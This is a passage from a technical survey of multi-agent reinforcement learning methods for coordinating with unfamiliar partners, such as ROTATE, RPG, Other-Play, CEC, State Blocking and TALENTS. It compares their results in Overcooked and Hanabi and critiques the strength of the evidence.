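ROTATE had the best average in five of the six tasks, but its lead was large only in Cramped Room. Its main strength is consistency, whereas CoMeDi, which came second in four of those five tasks, had the lowest average of any method in Asymmetric Advantages (168.3). ROTATE still earned less than half of the possible return with its worst partner in four of the five kitchens.

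Minimax Return performs best in Asymmetric Advantages because training with hostile partners teaches self-reliance, and each cook there can make and deliver soup alone. The same method performs worst in foraging (19.0) and Forced Coordination (36.3), where an agent needs its partner.

When paired with models that imitate human play, ROTATE had the highest average in only two of the five kitchens, though no rival was significantly better in any. CoMeDi was slightly ahead of ROTATE in Cramped Room and Counter Circuit but much worse in Asymmetric Advantages, where it scored 0.43 to ROTATE's 0.70, relative to what the imitation model earns with a copy of itself. Wang and colleagues did not run a study with human players.

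Wang and colleagues removed parts of ROTATE to test what each contributes, with three training runs per version. The ego agent did worse without the buffer in every task except Asymmetric Advantages, and it did worse in the same five tasks when regret was measured only from the start, with no competence bonus. Adding the bonus to that version narrowed the gap to ROTATE in four of the six tasks, and they conclude that this simpler bonus is enough to reduce sabotage in these games. Their theory gives good reason to measure regret at every state, but doing so helped less in the benchmarks than in the five-step game.

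The best weight for the bonus depends on the task. Larger weights improved play with new partners in foraging, Cramped Room and Coordination Ring, while medium weights were best in the other three kitchens. With large weights, the ego agent earned more in training because its teammates were easier to work with, but training with them didn't always prepare it for new partners.

In another test, a new agent trained with ROTATE's finished population instead of training while the population was being built. It matched the original ego agent in three tasks and did worse in three. The teammates are therefore useful for training other agents too, though introducing them gradually seems to help in some kitchen tasks.

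### Rational Policy Gradient

In November 2025, Lauffer and colleagues published Rational Policy Gradient (RPG), which enforces their rule that every adversary must be a best response to some partner. In the one-step game, F is never a best response, so an adversary facing an ego agent that plays A may choose D but not F. RPG sets no threshold for competence and needs no weight tuning to get this result.

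Checking this condition directly would mean searching through all possible partners, so RPG instead gives each adversary a training partner called a manipulator. The adversary learns only to earn a high return, mostly with its manipulator. The manipulator pursues the hostile goal, such as a low return for the ego agent, but it can influence the adversary only by changing what the adversary learns. This technique is known as opponent shaping.

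The one-step game shows how it works. Suppose the ego agent always plays A. The adversary plays D with probability q and C otherwise, and the manipulator plays B with probability m and A otherwise. Together, adversary and manipulator earn

(1 − q)(1 − m) + qm

The slope of this return with respect to q is 2m − 1. If the adversary takes a learning step of size α, its new probability of playing D is

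q′ = q + α(2m − 1)

The ego agent will then earn 1 − q′ with the adversary. Each small increase in m lowers this payoff by 2α times the increase, so the manipulator learns to play B more often. The adversary responds with D because D earns more with a partner that plays B more often. The manipulator cannot make E or F worth learning.

In larger games, networks replace the two probabilities, and one update has four parts:

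1. RPG copies the adversaries and lets each copy take one or more learning steps with its manipulator.
2. The updated copies play with the agents on which the hostile goal depends.
3. RPG works out how a change in each manipulator would have altered the copies' learning and thus the results, and updates the manipulators accordingly.
4. It discards the copies, and the real adversaries take one ordinary learning step with the new manipulators.

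The third part takes the most computation. A learning step already follows a gradient, so computing how the manipulator affects that step requires a gradient of a gradient. Estimates of this quantity from sampled games are noisy, so Lauffer and colleagues needed large batches of games to keep training stable. They report that adding manipulators made training about three times slower. They also avoided PPO, the standard learning algorithm that ROTATE uses, because they worried that its limits on each update would distort the higher-order gradients. They have no proof that training converges to adversaries that meet the condition.

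### Why adversaries practise with their victims

RPG also creates a distribution shift. An adversary trains with its manipulator, but the search scores it on its games with the ego agent. A manipulator could exploit this by keeping the adversary in a part of the game where it learns nothing useful. The adversary would then play badly with the ego agent because of inexperience.

Lauffer and colleagues therefore add partner-play, a small share ε of training in which the adversary learns to cooperate with the ego agent itself. In the one-step game with a manipulator that plays B, the adversary's objective is worth 1 − ε if it plays D and ε if it plays C. It still chooses D if ε is below one half. Above that, it would cooperate and the manipulator would have no influence. In their experiments, ε values of 0.05 to 0.1 were best for finding different conventions, and 0.1 to 0.2 for training robust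 agents.

Partner-play also closes a gap in the definition. The saboteur in the button game is a best response to a partner who presses left and plays B, because play with that partner never reaches the part of the game after the right button. Wang and colleagues raise this objection to the definition in general terms. With partner-play, the adversary also meets the ego agent after the right button and would learn to play C there. To lower the ego agent's return, the manipulator must then press the right button itself and play B, which teaches the adversary to play D honestly.

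### What RPG found

Lauffer and colleagues used RPG to train pairs of agents with different conventions by rewarding high returns in self-play and low returns in cross-play. They paired agents from five such runs with each other, with self-play agents, and with agents trained with the same method but without manipulators.

In Forced Coordination, two groups of self-play agents were completely incompatible, although they differed only in how strongly training encouraged random actions. When the RPG agents had to pick up the onions, they did almost perfectly with every partner, whichever way the partner passed the onions. In Coordination Ring and Counter Circuit, agents from separate RPG runs scored much higher with each other than self-play agents did.

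This is hard to attribute to the manipulators alone, because partner-play also lets the two agents in each pair practise cooperating with each other, which is a small amount of ordinary population training. A comparison with agents that get partner-play but no manipulators would separate the two effects.

A second experiment used two kinds of RPG adversary to search for weaknesses in already trained agents. They played a version of the coin game STORM in which players cannot see each other. One kind of adversary minimised the ego agent's return, and the other maximised its regret.

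| Training of the ego agent | Return at end of training | Attack that minimises return | Attack that maximises regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.16 |
| RPG, pair with different conventions | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.25 |
| RPG, adversary minimises return | 0.65 | 0.88 | 0.72 |
| RPG, adversary maximises regret | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.84 |

The attack on returns left the self-play agent almost unharmed, but the attack based on regret exposed a serious weakness. Regret is therefore useful even when a rule already excludes incompetent adversaries. The pair trained for different conventions was nearly as fragile as the self-play agent, so the good Overcooked results don't show that this version of RPG produces robust agents everywhere. Adversaries not bound by the rule reduced all these agents' returns to zero by collecting no coins.

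The agents in these experiments had no memory, and the Hanabi tests used decks with three or four colours. None of the tests involved people.

### Teammates from a model of cooperative play

In *Improving Human-AI Coordination through Online Adversarial Training and Generative Models*, Chaudhary, Liang and colleagues (2025) keep the adversary from directly controlling a teammate's behaviour. Their method, GOAT, starts with a variational autoencoder, in which one network compresses a recorded game into a short list of numbers and another uses such a list to choose a player's actions. For Overcooked, they train the autoencoder on 100,000 games between MEP agents and then freeze it.

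The adversary can only pick the list of numbers. The frozen network turns the list into a teammate, which plays one game with a copy of itself and one with the ego agent. The adversary learns to maximise the difference between the two returns, and the ego agent learns to reduce it. Early in training, the adversary's choices varied widely. Later they concentrated on one kind of teammate, then moved to another, presumably once the ego agent had adapted.

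Chaudhary and colleagues argue that the frozen model cannot produce saboteurs because it was trained only on cooperative play. MEP never rewards low cross-play returns, so its agents have no incentive to sabotage unfamiliar partners. But the model can still produce useless teammates. When the researchers had the adversary minimise returns instead of maximising regret, it kept choosing much the same teammates, including one that stood still in a corner, and the resulting ego agent did worse. The ego agent also creates situations that MEP agents may never have encountered, and the model is not guaranteed to behave sensibly in them.

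Estimating regret from a teammate's return with a copy of itself takes less compute than training a best response, but it can miss good teammates. For example, a cook that only serves soup earns nothing with its copy because neither fills the pot. Its estimated regret is therefore never above zero, even if the ego agent fails to fill the pot for it.

GOAT is the only one of the three methods that its designers tested with people. Forty participants each played six rounds, each with a different agent, in Counter Circuit and in a larger kitchen that accepts onions and tomatoes. The most informative comparison is with GAMMA, which trains with random teammates from the same kind of generative model, so it differs from GOAT only in lacking the adversary. In the larger kitchen, teams with the GOAT agent scored 38% more than teams with the best earlier method. In Counter Circuit, GOAT and GAMMA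 did not differ significantly. Chaudhary and colleagues suspect that both were close to the best possible score. Each agent played only 40 games across the two kitchens, so the size of the gain is uncertain.

### Which teammates get through?

The restrictions share a purpose but differ in which teammates they exclude. The table applies ROTATE's and RPG's restrictions to four teammates. The third teammate comes from the previous section's game with columns X, Y and Z. In that game, X earns 1 with a partner who plays A and 0 with one who plays B, while Y earns 0.9 and −1. The ego agent plays B in that game and A in the others.

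| Teammate | ROTATE | RPG |
|---|---|---|
| Plays F | Excluded if λ exceeds 0.5 | Excluded |
| Plays D after the left button, otherwise E | Excluded if λ₁ exceeds 0.5 | Allowed by the definition, discouraged by partner-play |
| Plays Y | Preferred to X unless λ exceeds 9 | Excluded |
| Clumsy but willing cook | Allowed | Excluded |

(For the one-step games, λ is the average of λ₁ and λ₂.)

Playing Y is irrational because X is better with every partner, so RPG rightly excludes Y. ROTATE counts Y as competent because it earns nearly the full return with a suitable partner. Including Y does little harm here, since the ego agent learns from practicing with Y to play A, which is also the right response to X.

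How the methods handle a clumsy cook is a more serious difference. Half-trained teammates helped FCP most in Overcooked, and real people make mistakes that no best response would. RPG's adversaries can be clumsy only by accident, before training has finished. ROTATE can keep a clumsy cook if it causes enough regret, and GOAT can if the recorded games contain similar players.

GOAT's restriction also depends on those recordings in the other cases. The adversary cannot produce a convention that no MEP agent uses and that the network cannot form by blending the ones it has learned. ROTATE and RPG have no such limit in principle, but both must discover every convention by trial and error. None of the three papers compares its method with either of the other two.

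## Can varying the task replace varying the partners?

An agent that practises one task millions of times can form habits around any feature of the task that never changes, and a new partner may not share those habits. Two cooks who always find the pot in the same corner may learn to walk clockwise because both did so early in training. If the pot moved between episodes, they would need a rule that works wherever the pot is, and a new partner is more likely to share such a rule. Several methods therefore vary the task during training, and some train the agent only with a copy of itself.

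### Relabelling the task

Other-Play, the method of Hu and colleagues, only renames the parts of a task that are interchangeable. A symmetry φ is a one-to-one relabelling of states, observations and actions that leaves the rules and rewards unchanged. In the lever game, φ can shuffle the nine levers worth 1. In a square room with a goal in the middle, it can swap left and right, as long as it also swaps the actions that move the agent left and right. Other-Play maximises the average over all symmetries of

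J(π₁, φ(π₂))

where φ(π₂) is the partner's policy under the new labels. In practice, each player gets its own random relabelling at the start of every episode, and ordinary self-play training does the rest.

Suppose an agent pulls the 0.9 lever with probability p and otherwise pulls one of the nine levers worth 1. Both players pull the 0.9 lever with probability p². With probability (1 − p)² both choose among the other nine, and the relabelling then makes them match only one time in nine, even if the policy always prefers the same lever. The expected return is

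0.9p² + (1 − p)²/9

This is 0.11 at p = 0 and reaches its maximum of 0.9 at p = 1.

Hu and colleagues also consider two designers who train agents without coordinating. They prove that if one designer uses Other-Play, the other cannot do better with a different method, and that no other stable pair of methods scores higher. This is because, when a game comes without labels, a training run is equally likely to produce any relabelled version of a policy. A partner from another run therefore behaves like a random relabelling, which is the partner Other-Play trains for.

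In Hanabi, the five colours are interchangeable, so in their 2020 experiments Hu and colleagues shuffled them separately for each player. They tested this with and without an auxiliary task in which the agent predicts whether its cards are playable or safe to discard. These are the average scores of twelve agents per method, out of 25 points:

| Training | With its own copy | With agents from other runs |
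|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| Self-play and Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| Self-play and auxiliary task | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| All three | 24.06 | 22.07 |

The auxiliary task alone helped slightly more than Other-Play alone. The twenty board game players averaged 9.15 points with a self-play agent and 15.75 with an Other-Play agent trained with all three. Both averages include points from games in which the team lost all its lives. Teams with the Other-Play agent scored higher on 15 of the 20 decks and tied on two (p = .004).

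Relabelling breaks only those conventions that treat interchangeable things differently. One Other-Play agent used every colour hint to tell its partner to play the fifth card, so shuffling the colours doesn't affect that convention.

Other-Play also needs a designer to supply the symmetries. This is easy in Hanabi, but in a kitchen, walking clockwise and anticlockwise may work equally well even though no relabelling turns one route into the other, as happens when the pot and the serving counter are not mirror images. *Expected Return Symmetries* (2025) addresses this by learning from play which relabellings preserve a policy's expected return. These include all exact symmetries and others, and training with them gave significantly better cross-play than training with the exact ones alone. However, the search covers only one-to-one relabellings of actions and observations, and its success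 depends heavily on the policies it learns from.

### A new kitchen in every episode

*Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination* (Jha, Carvalho and colleagues, 2025) introduces CEC, a method that varies the layout instead of the partners. CEC trains a single policy with a copy of itself to maximise the average of J(π, π) over a large set of layouts, and it needs no population of partners.

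The first test was a small game in which two agents start on opposite sides of an open grid. They lose 1 point per step and earn 3 points whenever they stand on different green cells. In the fixed version, both cells are equally far from both agents, so the agents have to settle who takes which. Self-play agents failed with partners from other training runs. Fictitious Co-Play (FCP) did better but failed once the cells and starting positions moved. CEC agents trained on random arrangements that excluded the fixed one. With new partners, they scored 0.931 in the fixed version, on a scale where an ideal partner gets 0.955, and 0.966 in 100 other new arrangements. A likely reason is that in a random arrangement one agent is usually closer to one of the cells, so two agents that have never trained together can both follow the rule of taking the nearer cell.

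CEC did much worse when Jha and colleagues added two pink cells and rewarded the agents for occupying either both green cells or both pink ones. Its score in the fixed version fell to 0.404, which was still higher than FCP's 0.251. Moving the cells around does not help two strangers agree on a colour, because a pair that always chooses green has a private convention that works in every arrangement, like the Hanabi code that worked for every colour.

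For Overcooked, Jha and colleagues wrote a program that can generate up to 1.16 × 10¹⁷ kitchens. It takes the walls of one of the five usual kitchens, places pots, onions, plates and serving counters at random where a cook can reach them, and sometimes rotates the result. The five original kitchens served only as tests, but they were not entirely new to CEC because it had trained within the same walls.

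The comparison methods were self-play, FCP and E3T. E3T is a form of self-play that makes one partner act partly at random and trains a network to predict the other player's actions. These three methods were trained separately in each of the five kitchens. Every method trained for 3 billion steps, and each agent then played with agents from other runs of the same method. CEC averaged 130.5 over the five kitchens, more than any of the other methods, even though they had trained there. In 100 other generated kitchens, FCP and E3T scored zero. Training CEC for a further 100 million steps in one of the original kitchens made it better there and worse in the generated ones.

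Eighty people then played with the agents, half in Counter Circuit and half in Coordination Ring. Their teams scored higher with CEC than with FCP (p < .001) but lower than with E3T. Participants still rated CEC as more adaptable and less frustrating than the other agents, and it collided with them least often. Jha and colleagues suggest that CEC gets out of people's way even when doing so lowers the score. They also note that its cross-play scores were still rising when training ended.

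### Choosing the most difficult kitchens

CEC draws its kitchens at random. *Automatic Curriculum Design for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination* (You, Ha and colleagues, 2025) instead chooses kitchens that the ego agent finds difficult. It generates 6,000 small kitchens and checks that the cooks can reach everything they need. The ego agent trains with frozen earlier versions of itself. Each of these partners has a list of up to 1,000 kitchens in which it and the ego agent get the lowest returns together. Training favours the partner with the lowest return on its list, and then the kitchens with the lowest returns on that list. It also mixes in random kitchens to find new difficult ones.

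Similar methods for competitive games choose layouts by regret. You and colleagues argue that return suits cooperation better, and choosing by return improved play with a model of human behaviour in all five test kitchens. This seems to contradict the results with ROTATE and GOAT, where choosing teammates by regret worked better than choosing them by low return. But the regret-based methods in the kitchen tests estimated regret from the agent's own predictions of its return, and this estimate led training towards easy kitchens. The comparison is therefore weak evidence against true regret. You and colleagues also acknowledge that choosing by low return can favour combinations that are too hard to learn from.

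In a study with 20 people, their agent scored higher than the other agents in four of the five test kitchens, but not in the hardest one. All the other agents had also trained on varied kitchens, so the study shows how to choose kitchens for training but not whether varying them works better than varying partners.

### Blocking parts of one kitchen

State Blocking, which Kang and colleagues published in May 2026, needs no new layouts. It picks a game state and penalises a pair of agents for reaching it, so the pair must find another, often slightly slower, way to do the job. This gives the ego agent competent partners with different routines, whereas adding random actions mostly produces clumsy partners.

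With a set of blocked states S̃ and a penalty weight α, the pair's reward at each step is

R − α × Σ 1/(‖s − s̃‖ + ε)

where s is the state the pair has just reached, the sum runs over the blocked states s̃, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The penalty grows as the pair approaches a blocked state. One policy learns to handle every choice of blocked states because it receives the list as an input, so a single network can stand in for a whole population. The ego agent plays half its games with this policy and half with its own copy. It earns the normal reward and never learns which states are blocked.

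Blocking the only way to pick up a plate would produce a useless partner. Kang and colleagues therefore estimate ΔV, the amount by which blocking each state lowers the expected return, and choose states to block with probability proportional to exp(−β × ΔV). They raise β from 0 to 1 during training, so the choice starts out uniform. At β = 1, they block a state with a ΔV of 0.5 about twelve times as often as one with a ΔV of 3.

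In the game where four agents must walk to four different goals, the method's agents scored 957.2 with agents from other runs, compared with 236.3 for FCP, the next-best method. The average cross-play returns in Overcooked were as follows.

| Kitchen | Self-play | FCP | MEP | E3T | CEC | State Blocking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 187 | 227 | 205 | 165 | 219 | 256 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 499 | 479 | 64 | 226 | 251 | 493 |
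| Coordination Ring | 41 | 166 | 143 | 98 | 175 | 316 |
| Forced Coordination | 10 | 140 | 43 | 105 | 81 | 160 |
| Counter Circuit | 32 | 107 | 83 | 38 | 52 | 168 |

Part of State Blocking's lead comes from better play in general. In Counter Circuit, its agents earned 246 when paired with copies of themselves, compared with 158 for self-play agents. Kang and colleagues also tuned the penalty weight and the number of blocked states for each kitchen. MEP's score of 64 in Asymmetric Advantages, where even self-play agents earned 499 with unfamiliar partners, suggests that its training went wrong.

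Removing the blocked partners hurt performance most, lowering the average over the five kitchens from 278.6 to 126.4. The average fell to 144.8 when the ego agent no longer played with a copy of itself, and to 239.4 when training chose blocked states uniformly.

Forty people each played 35 one-minute games, and State Blocking had the highest score in all five kitchens. It averaged 2.9 deliveries per game, slightly more than E3T's 2.6, while FCP averaged 1.4. In cross-play, however, E3T had scored below FCP in every kitchen. Cross-play between agents from the same method can therefore rank methods differently than play with people does.

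State Blocking doesn't really replace varied partners. It varies the task to produce them, and the ego agent itself always plays the original game.

### Varying partners and kitchens together

Jha and colleagues tried to combine varied tasks with varied partners by training E3T on generated kitchens with a partner that acted at random half the time. The resulting agent averaged 28.2 in the five original kitchens, compared with 130.5 for plain CEC, and earned about half as much as CEC in training. They suspected that a noisy partner in a constantly changing kitchen requires a larger network and longer training. The test is also weak evidence about partners with different conventions, because random actions do not form a convention.

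Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, built the partners differently, by training six CEC agents separately and saving each at an early, middle and late stage, as FCP does. Their method, CECP, then trains the ego agent with these frozen partners across the generated kitchens.

The ego agent also learned to predict the next state of the kitchen as an auxiliary task. Part of its network condenses the episode so far into a list of numbers. One output uses this list to choose an action, and another uses the list and the chosen action to make the prediction. If the partner is about to put an onion in the pot, a correct prediction has to include that. The list therefore has to carry information about the partner as well as the kitchen. Cross-play returns dropped clearly without the auxiliary task.

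In a foraging game, two agents earn a reward for staying at the same one of two goals, whose positions change. CEC agents coped with new positions when the partner was familiar but did worse with a new partner. When both the partner and the positions were new, they earned about half as much as CECP agents. Varied layouts were not enough because, as with the pink and green cells, a pair can agree on a goal by using a rule that works in every layout.

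The CEC agents in Overcooked also kept different habits. In the same position in Coordination Ring, some set off clockwise and others anticlockwise. Each agent had trained in a vast range of kitchens, but only with a copy of itself, which shared its habits.

CECP had the highest average cross-play return in the five original kitchens, even though it had not trained in them and its single-kitchen rivals, including FCP, MEP and CoMeDi, had. It also beat CEC in 100 other new kitchens. In a study with 73 people in Counter Circuit and Coordination Ring, teams with CECP scored significantly higher than teams with FCP, MEP, CoMeDi, CEC or PACE, a method that rewards an agent for identifying its partner. But the study did not include E3T, which had outscored CEC with people in the same two kitchens.

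Variety among the extra partners does not by itself explain the result. By the Jensen-Shannon measure, the CECP population averaged 0.299 over the five kitchens, about the same as FCP's 0.309 and well below CoMeDi's 0.429. What the ego agent learned about its partners may matter more. Zhang and colleagues could tell from its condensed list whether a partner came from the early, middle or late stage of training, and this became easier as an episode went on. They could not do this with CEC agents. The ego agent also used this information to choose its actions. In one Coordination Ring situation, it filled the nearest pot when its partner was skilled, but with a beginner it put its onion in the pot that needed only one more, so that at least one soup would start cooking.

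The comparison with CEC does not separate the effects of the partners, the prediction task and longer training. CECP trains six partners and an ego agent for 3 billion steps each, a total of 21 billion, which is seven times as many as one CEC agent.

### Which is the better use of computation?

The two direct comparisons of CEC and FCP on the five original kitchens gave conflicting results. CEC beat FCP in cross-play when Jha and colleagues trained both for 3 billion steps. When Kang and colleagues again trained CEC for 3 billion steps but trained the FCP agents for only 30 million per kitchen, FCP won in four of the five kitchens. The second comparison may be unfair to CEC, because Kang and colleagues list "5" as CEC's number of generated environments. This may just refer to the five sets of walls, but it may also mean that the agent saw far fewer layouts than it should have.

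In that experiment, one CEC run took 44 hours and 15 minutes. FCP took an average of 3 hours and 12 minutes per kitchen, including the time to train its partner population, and State Blocking took 2 hours and 27 minutes. In the time it takes to train one CEC agent, a designer could train FCP agents for about 14 kitchens or State Blocking agents for about 18.

If the kitchen is known in advance, varying the partners is probably the better use of computation. Varying the layouts is clearly better when the agent must also work in kitchens it has never seen, where the methods trained in a single kitchen earned no reward. This requires a program that can generate many solvable versions of the task. But an agent that has practised only with its own copy can still keep any private convention that works in every version, which is why CECP also varies the partners.

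## Can an agent adjust when its partner is unfamiliar or changes during play?

An agent whose partners need different responses has to work out which kind of partner it has, usually from the partner's actions alone. A single network with memory can learn to do this on its own, as the CECP agent did when it treated beginners and skilled cooks differently. But such training often produces a compromise strategy that works only passably with everyone. Several methods therefore learn a set of partner types, train a response to each, and estimate the partner's type during play.

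A partner may also change its policy in the middle of an episode, and what the agent has learned about the old policy then misleads it. Using a longer history of the partner's behavior makes it easier for the agent to identify a partner whose policy stays fixed, but harder to notice when the policy changes.

### A learned space of strategies

TALENTS, a method from *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025), finds its partner types in recorded games between agents. Like GOAT, it uses a variational autoencoder. This one compresses 50 steps of a player's game into a list of eight numbers, then predicts the player's next 50 actions from that list and the current state. A clustering algorithm sorts these lists into K groups, choosing K by how cleanly the groups separate. In one kitchen, this gave 11 types.

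The ego agent trains with partners that the autoencoder generates from one cluster at a time, and it receives the cluster's label. For each cluster, it learns bonuses and penalties that make some of its actions more likely and others less likely.

Nobody supplies the label for an unseen partner. TALENTS therefore gives every cluster a weight of 1/K at the start and goes through these steps again and again:

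1. The ego agent plays its response to the cluster with the largest weight.
2. It observes the partner's action and looks up the probability p that each cluster gave to that action.
3. It multiplies each cluster's weight by p^η and rescales the weights so that they sum to 1.
4. It moves every weight part of the way back towards equality, from w to (1 − α)w + α/K.

The last step, known as fixed share, ensures that no cluster's weight ever falls below α/K.

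The tests used a harder version of Overcooked, with two recipes, three cooking stations and a bonus for fast deliveries. The unseen partners were 12 agents trained with extra rewards or penalties for particular jobs, such as washing plates. For comparison, the researchers trained GAMMA and a plain best response, which is a single policy trained with the whole population. The table shows average scores for a population of 24 agents with such job preferences.

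| Kitchen | TALENTS | GAMMA | Plain best response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open | 842 | 574 | 470 |
| Hallway | 643 | 513 | 454 |
| Ring | 648 | 388 | 640 |
| Forced Coordination | 57 | 48 | 79 |

With populations from FCP and MEP, TALENTS again led in the first three kitchens but scored lower than the plain best response in Forced Coordination (34 against 56 with FCP, and 37 against 50 with MEP). The designers attribute this to the kitchen's strict division of work, which leaves a team with an unskilled partner almost no reward to learn from. The autoencoder generates many unskilled partners, and TALENTS, like MEP, trains more often with difficult ones, which worsens the problem.

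The designers also varied the number of clusters, apparently in the open kitchen. The agent scored 866 with eleven clusters and 651 with one. With one cluster there is nothing to identify, but the agent still scored far higher than the plain best responses there, which ranged from 427 to 470. A good part of the advantage must therefore come from the generated partners or other features of the training rather than from identifying the partner. The scores also rose and fell unevenly as the number of clusters changed, with 620 for four and 725 for fourteen.

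A further comparison tested TALENTS against two other methods that model the partner. Averaged over the kitchens, TALENTS scored 606, E3T 549 and PACE 313. PACE was designed to learn about a partner over several episodes, and the designers of TALENTS think one episode was too short for it.

In an online study, each of 119 participants played three four-minute games in one of three kitchens, one game each with TALENTS, GAMMA and the plain best response. Teams with TALENTS scored significantly higher than teams with either other agent (p < .05), and participants rated TALENTS above the plain best response for fluency and trust. The researchers excluded inactive players and people who failed attention checks. Judging by their test statistics, about 86 people remained in the score analysis and 64 in the ratings analysis.

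### Choosing a response by predicting intentions

Ni and colleagues, whose signalling game appeared in the first section, published a related method in February 2026 called Theory of Mind-based Best Response Selection (TBS). "Theory of mind" is the psychological term for reasoning about what others believe and intend. TBS groups partners by how well they play together, whereas TALENTS groups them by how they act. For two pairs of agents, A and B, the similarity is the sum of the two cross-play returns divided by the sum of the two self-play returns. If pair A earns 200, pair B earns 100, and the two mixed pairings earn 90 and 60, the similarity is 150/300, or 0.5.

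A clustering algorithm finds groups of compatible agents, three of them in a large open kitchen, and a separate response policy trains with each group. TBS also trains a network for each group to predict what its members will do next, in terms of jobs such as putting an onion in a particular pot. One more network, the global one, learns the same task from all groups together. With an unseen partner, TBS then works as follows:

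1. It begins with a randomly chosen response, because it has no evidence yet.
2. At each step, all the networks predict the partner's next job from what the ego agent has seen so far.
3. TBS measures how far each group's predictions are from those of the global network and adds this to the group's running total.
4. It plays the response that belongs to the group with the smallest total.

Suppose the global network gives a probability of 0.9 that the partner will fetch an onion. A group whose own network gives 0.8 adds only 0.04 to its total for that job, while a group whose network gives 0.3 adds 1.03. The global network can recognise habits from the history, so its prediction serves as an estimate of what the current partner will do. TALENTS compares its clusters with the actions the partner took, but this method compares its groups with a prediction, so an error in the global network can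 make the wrong group look closest.

Ni and colleagues tested TBS in seven Overcooked kitchens with ten unseen partners. TBS matched or beat a plain best response in six of the seven kitchens when the agents could see the whole kitchen, and in all seven when they could see only part of it. In Counter Circuit, both methods improved as the number of training agents grew from 5 to 75, but TBS improved more. In the signalling game, a single policy did as well as TBS when trained with few partners, but when trained with many it stopped adapting and played much the same way with everyone.

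Removing either the clustering or the selection lowered the average score. But average scores were similar whether the networks predicted 44 detailed jobs or just the six basic moves. The tests did not include people. The unseen partners came from the same procedure as the training partners, with different random rewards, so the results are weak evidence of how well the agents would work with other kinds of partners.

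### When the partner changes halfway

TBS adds up evidence from the whole episode. Ni and colleagues also tried using only the most recent steps, which should help when a partner changes, and found that longer windows generally did better. But their partners never changed, so the test could not show the benefit of a shorter window.

Relying too heavily on old observations of a partner is a well-known danger in ad hoc teamwork. Most methods that infer a partner's type assume that the type stays the same, and Mirsky and colleagues note that an agent may be slow to recognise a type it has assigned a very low probability. If the probability is zero, multiplying it by the likelihood of new evidence leaves it at zero.

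Fixed share avoids this. Suppose an agent using the settings from TALENTS (η = 0.2 and α = 0.4) has two clusters, A and B, and its partner behaves like A. Cluster A gives each of the partner's actions a probability of 0.8, and cluster B gives it 0.2. Without fixed share, A's weight is about a trillion times B's after 100 steps. If the partner then starts behaving like B, the agent needs another 100 steps to bring the weights level. With fixed share, A's weight never gets much above 0.60, and B overtakes it two steps after the change. The drawback is that two uncharacteristic actions in a row also make the agent switch to the wrong cluster.

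The TALENTS paper tested this by replacing the partner at step 1,200 of a 2,400-step episode. A version of the agent without fixed share failed to update its estimate and earned less in the second half, which is consistent with it having 1,200 steps of earlier evidence to overcome.

Fixed share also comes with a mathematical guarantee. Take the best sequence of m clusters that anyone could pick with hindsight, for an episode of T steps. With a well-chosen α, the total prediction error exceeds that of this sequence by at most an amount of order

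√(T × (m ln K + m ln(T/m)))

The paper's guarantee covers how well the agent predicts its partner's actions, not how much reward the team earns. It therefore doesn't support the paper's conclusion that, with a truly new partner, the agent does no worse than the best response to the closest known strategy. A cluster may predict most of a cook's steps correctly but miss the one habit that matters for the reward, such as which pot the cook uses.

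PACE takes a blunter approach: it monitors its reward for signs that its partners have changed, then erases what it has learned about the old ones and starts exploring again. *Fast Peer Adaptation with Context-aware Exploration* (2024) tested it over ten episodes of a partially observable Overcooked, replacing its partners after the fifth without telling it. PACE succeeded in 43.5% of cases, compared with 55.3% when the partners stayed the same. The two other agents in the test succeeded in about 12%. Some loss is unavoidable because the agent has to get to know its partners twice in ten episodes instead of once.

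### Fastap

Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2023), from the research group behind Macop, studied teammate changes within an episode two years before TALENTS. *Fast Teammate Adaptation in the Presence of Sudden Policy Change* describes a game with a hidden timer of random length. When the timer runs out, a new set of teammates, possibly of a different size, takes over without notice, and the timer restarts.

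Their method, Fastap, generates groups of teammates one after another and sorts them into clusters by behaviour. It doesn't fix the number of clusters in advance, as L-BRDiv must fix its number of teammates. Instead it uses a Chinese Restaurant Process, named after a story in which each new customer either joins an occupied table, with a probability that grows with the number of people already there, or sits down at an empty one. When group k arrives, the starting probabilities are

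- n/(k − 1 + α) for an existing cluster with n groups
- α/(k − 1 + α) for a new cluster

Fastap multiplies each of these by the likelihood of the group's actions under that cluster. Suppose five groups have formed clusters of three and two, and α is 1. The sixth group starts with probabilities of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6 for the larger cluster, the smaller cluster and a new one. If its actions fit both existing clusters equally well and are four times as likely under a new cluster, the products are 0.50, 0.33 and 0.67, so Fastap assigns it to a new cluster. If its actions are only twice as likely under a new cluster, it joins the larger one.

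The ego agents then train with teammates from the different clusters. A recurrent network, the context encoder, reads the episode so far and produces a context vector z, a list of numbers that is meant to identify the current teammates. Its training minimises

Σₘ E[‖zₜ − z̄ₘ‖²] − log det(R)

Here z̄ₘ is a running average of the vectors for cluster m, and the matrix R contains pairwise comparisons of these averages. The first term pulls the vector towards its cluster's average at every step, so that it settles early in the episode and stays there. The second term pushes the averages of different clusters apart. This encoder takes the full state of the game as input, which is available only in training. Each ego agent therefore also has a local encoder, which learns to approximate the same information from the agent's own observations. The agent uses this estimate when choosing its actions.

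Zhang and colleagues tested Fastap in Level-Based Foraging, Predator-Prey, a landmark game and a StarCraft scenario. They report that it outperformed several other methods, both with fixed teammates and with teammates that changed during an episode.

Teammates changed during an episode only in the tests. In training, they came from one cluster throughout each episode, so the encoder had no practice with switches, and the first term of its training objective rewarded it for keeping the context steady. To handle a switch, it has to adjust quickly to recent observations, as it learned to do at the start of episodes. That may work less well after a long run of evidence for another cluster. Training with some switches would be an obvious remedy, though it might make the context less steady when nothing has changed.

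Work on changing partners continues, sometimes with much stronger assumptions. *Adapting to Changes in Agent Behavior via Finite-Depth Policy Sensitivity* (2026), from October, describes the other agent's behaviour by a parameter κ and calculates how the best policy parameters θ* shift when κ changes slightly. The corrected policy is

θ*(κ_old) + (∂θ*/∂κ) × (κ_new − κ_old)

This is a better starting point for further learning than the old policy. But the method needs both values of κ, known beforehand or identified from data, so it assumes that the hardest part of what Fastap and TALENTS do is already done. Because it is a first-order correction, it is also better suited to small changes than to a switch to another convention.

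### Does experience with a partner help?

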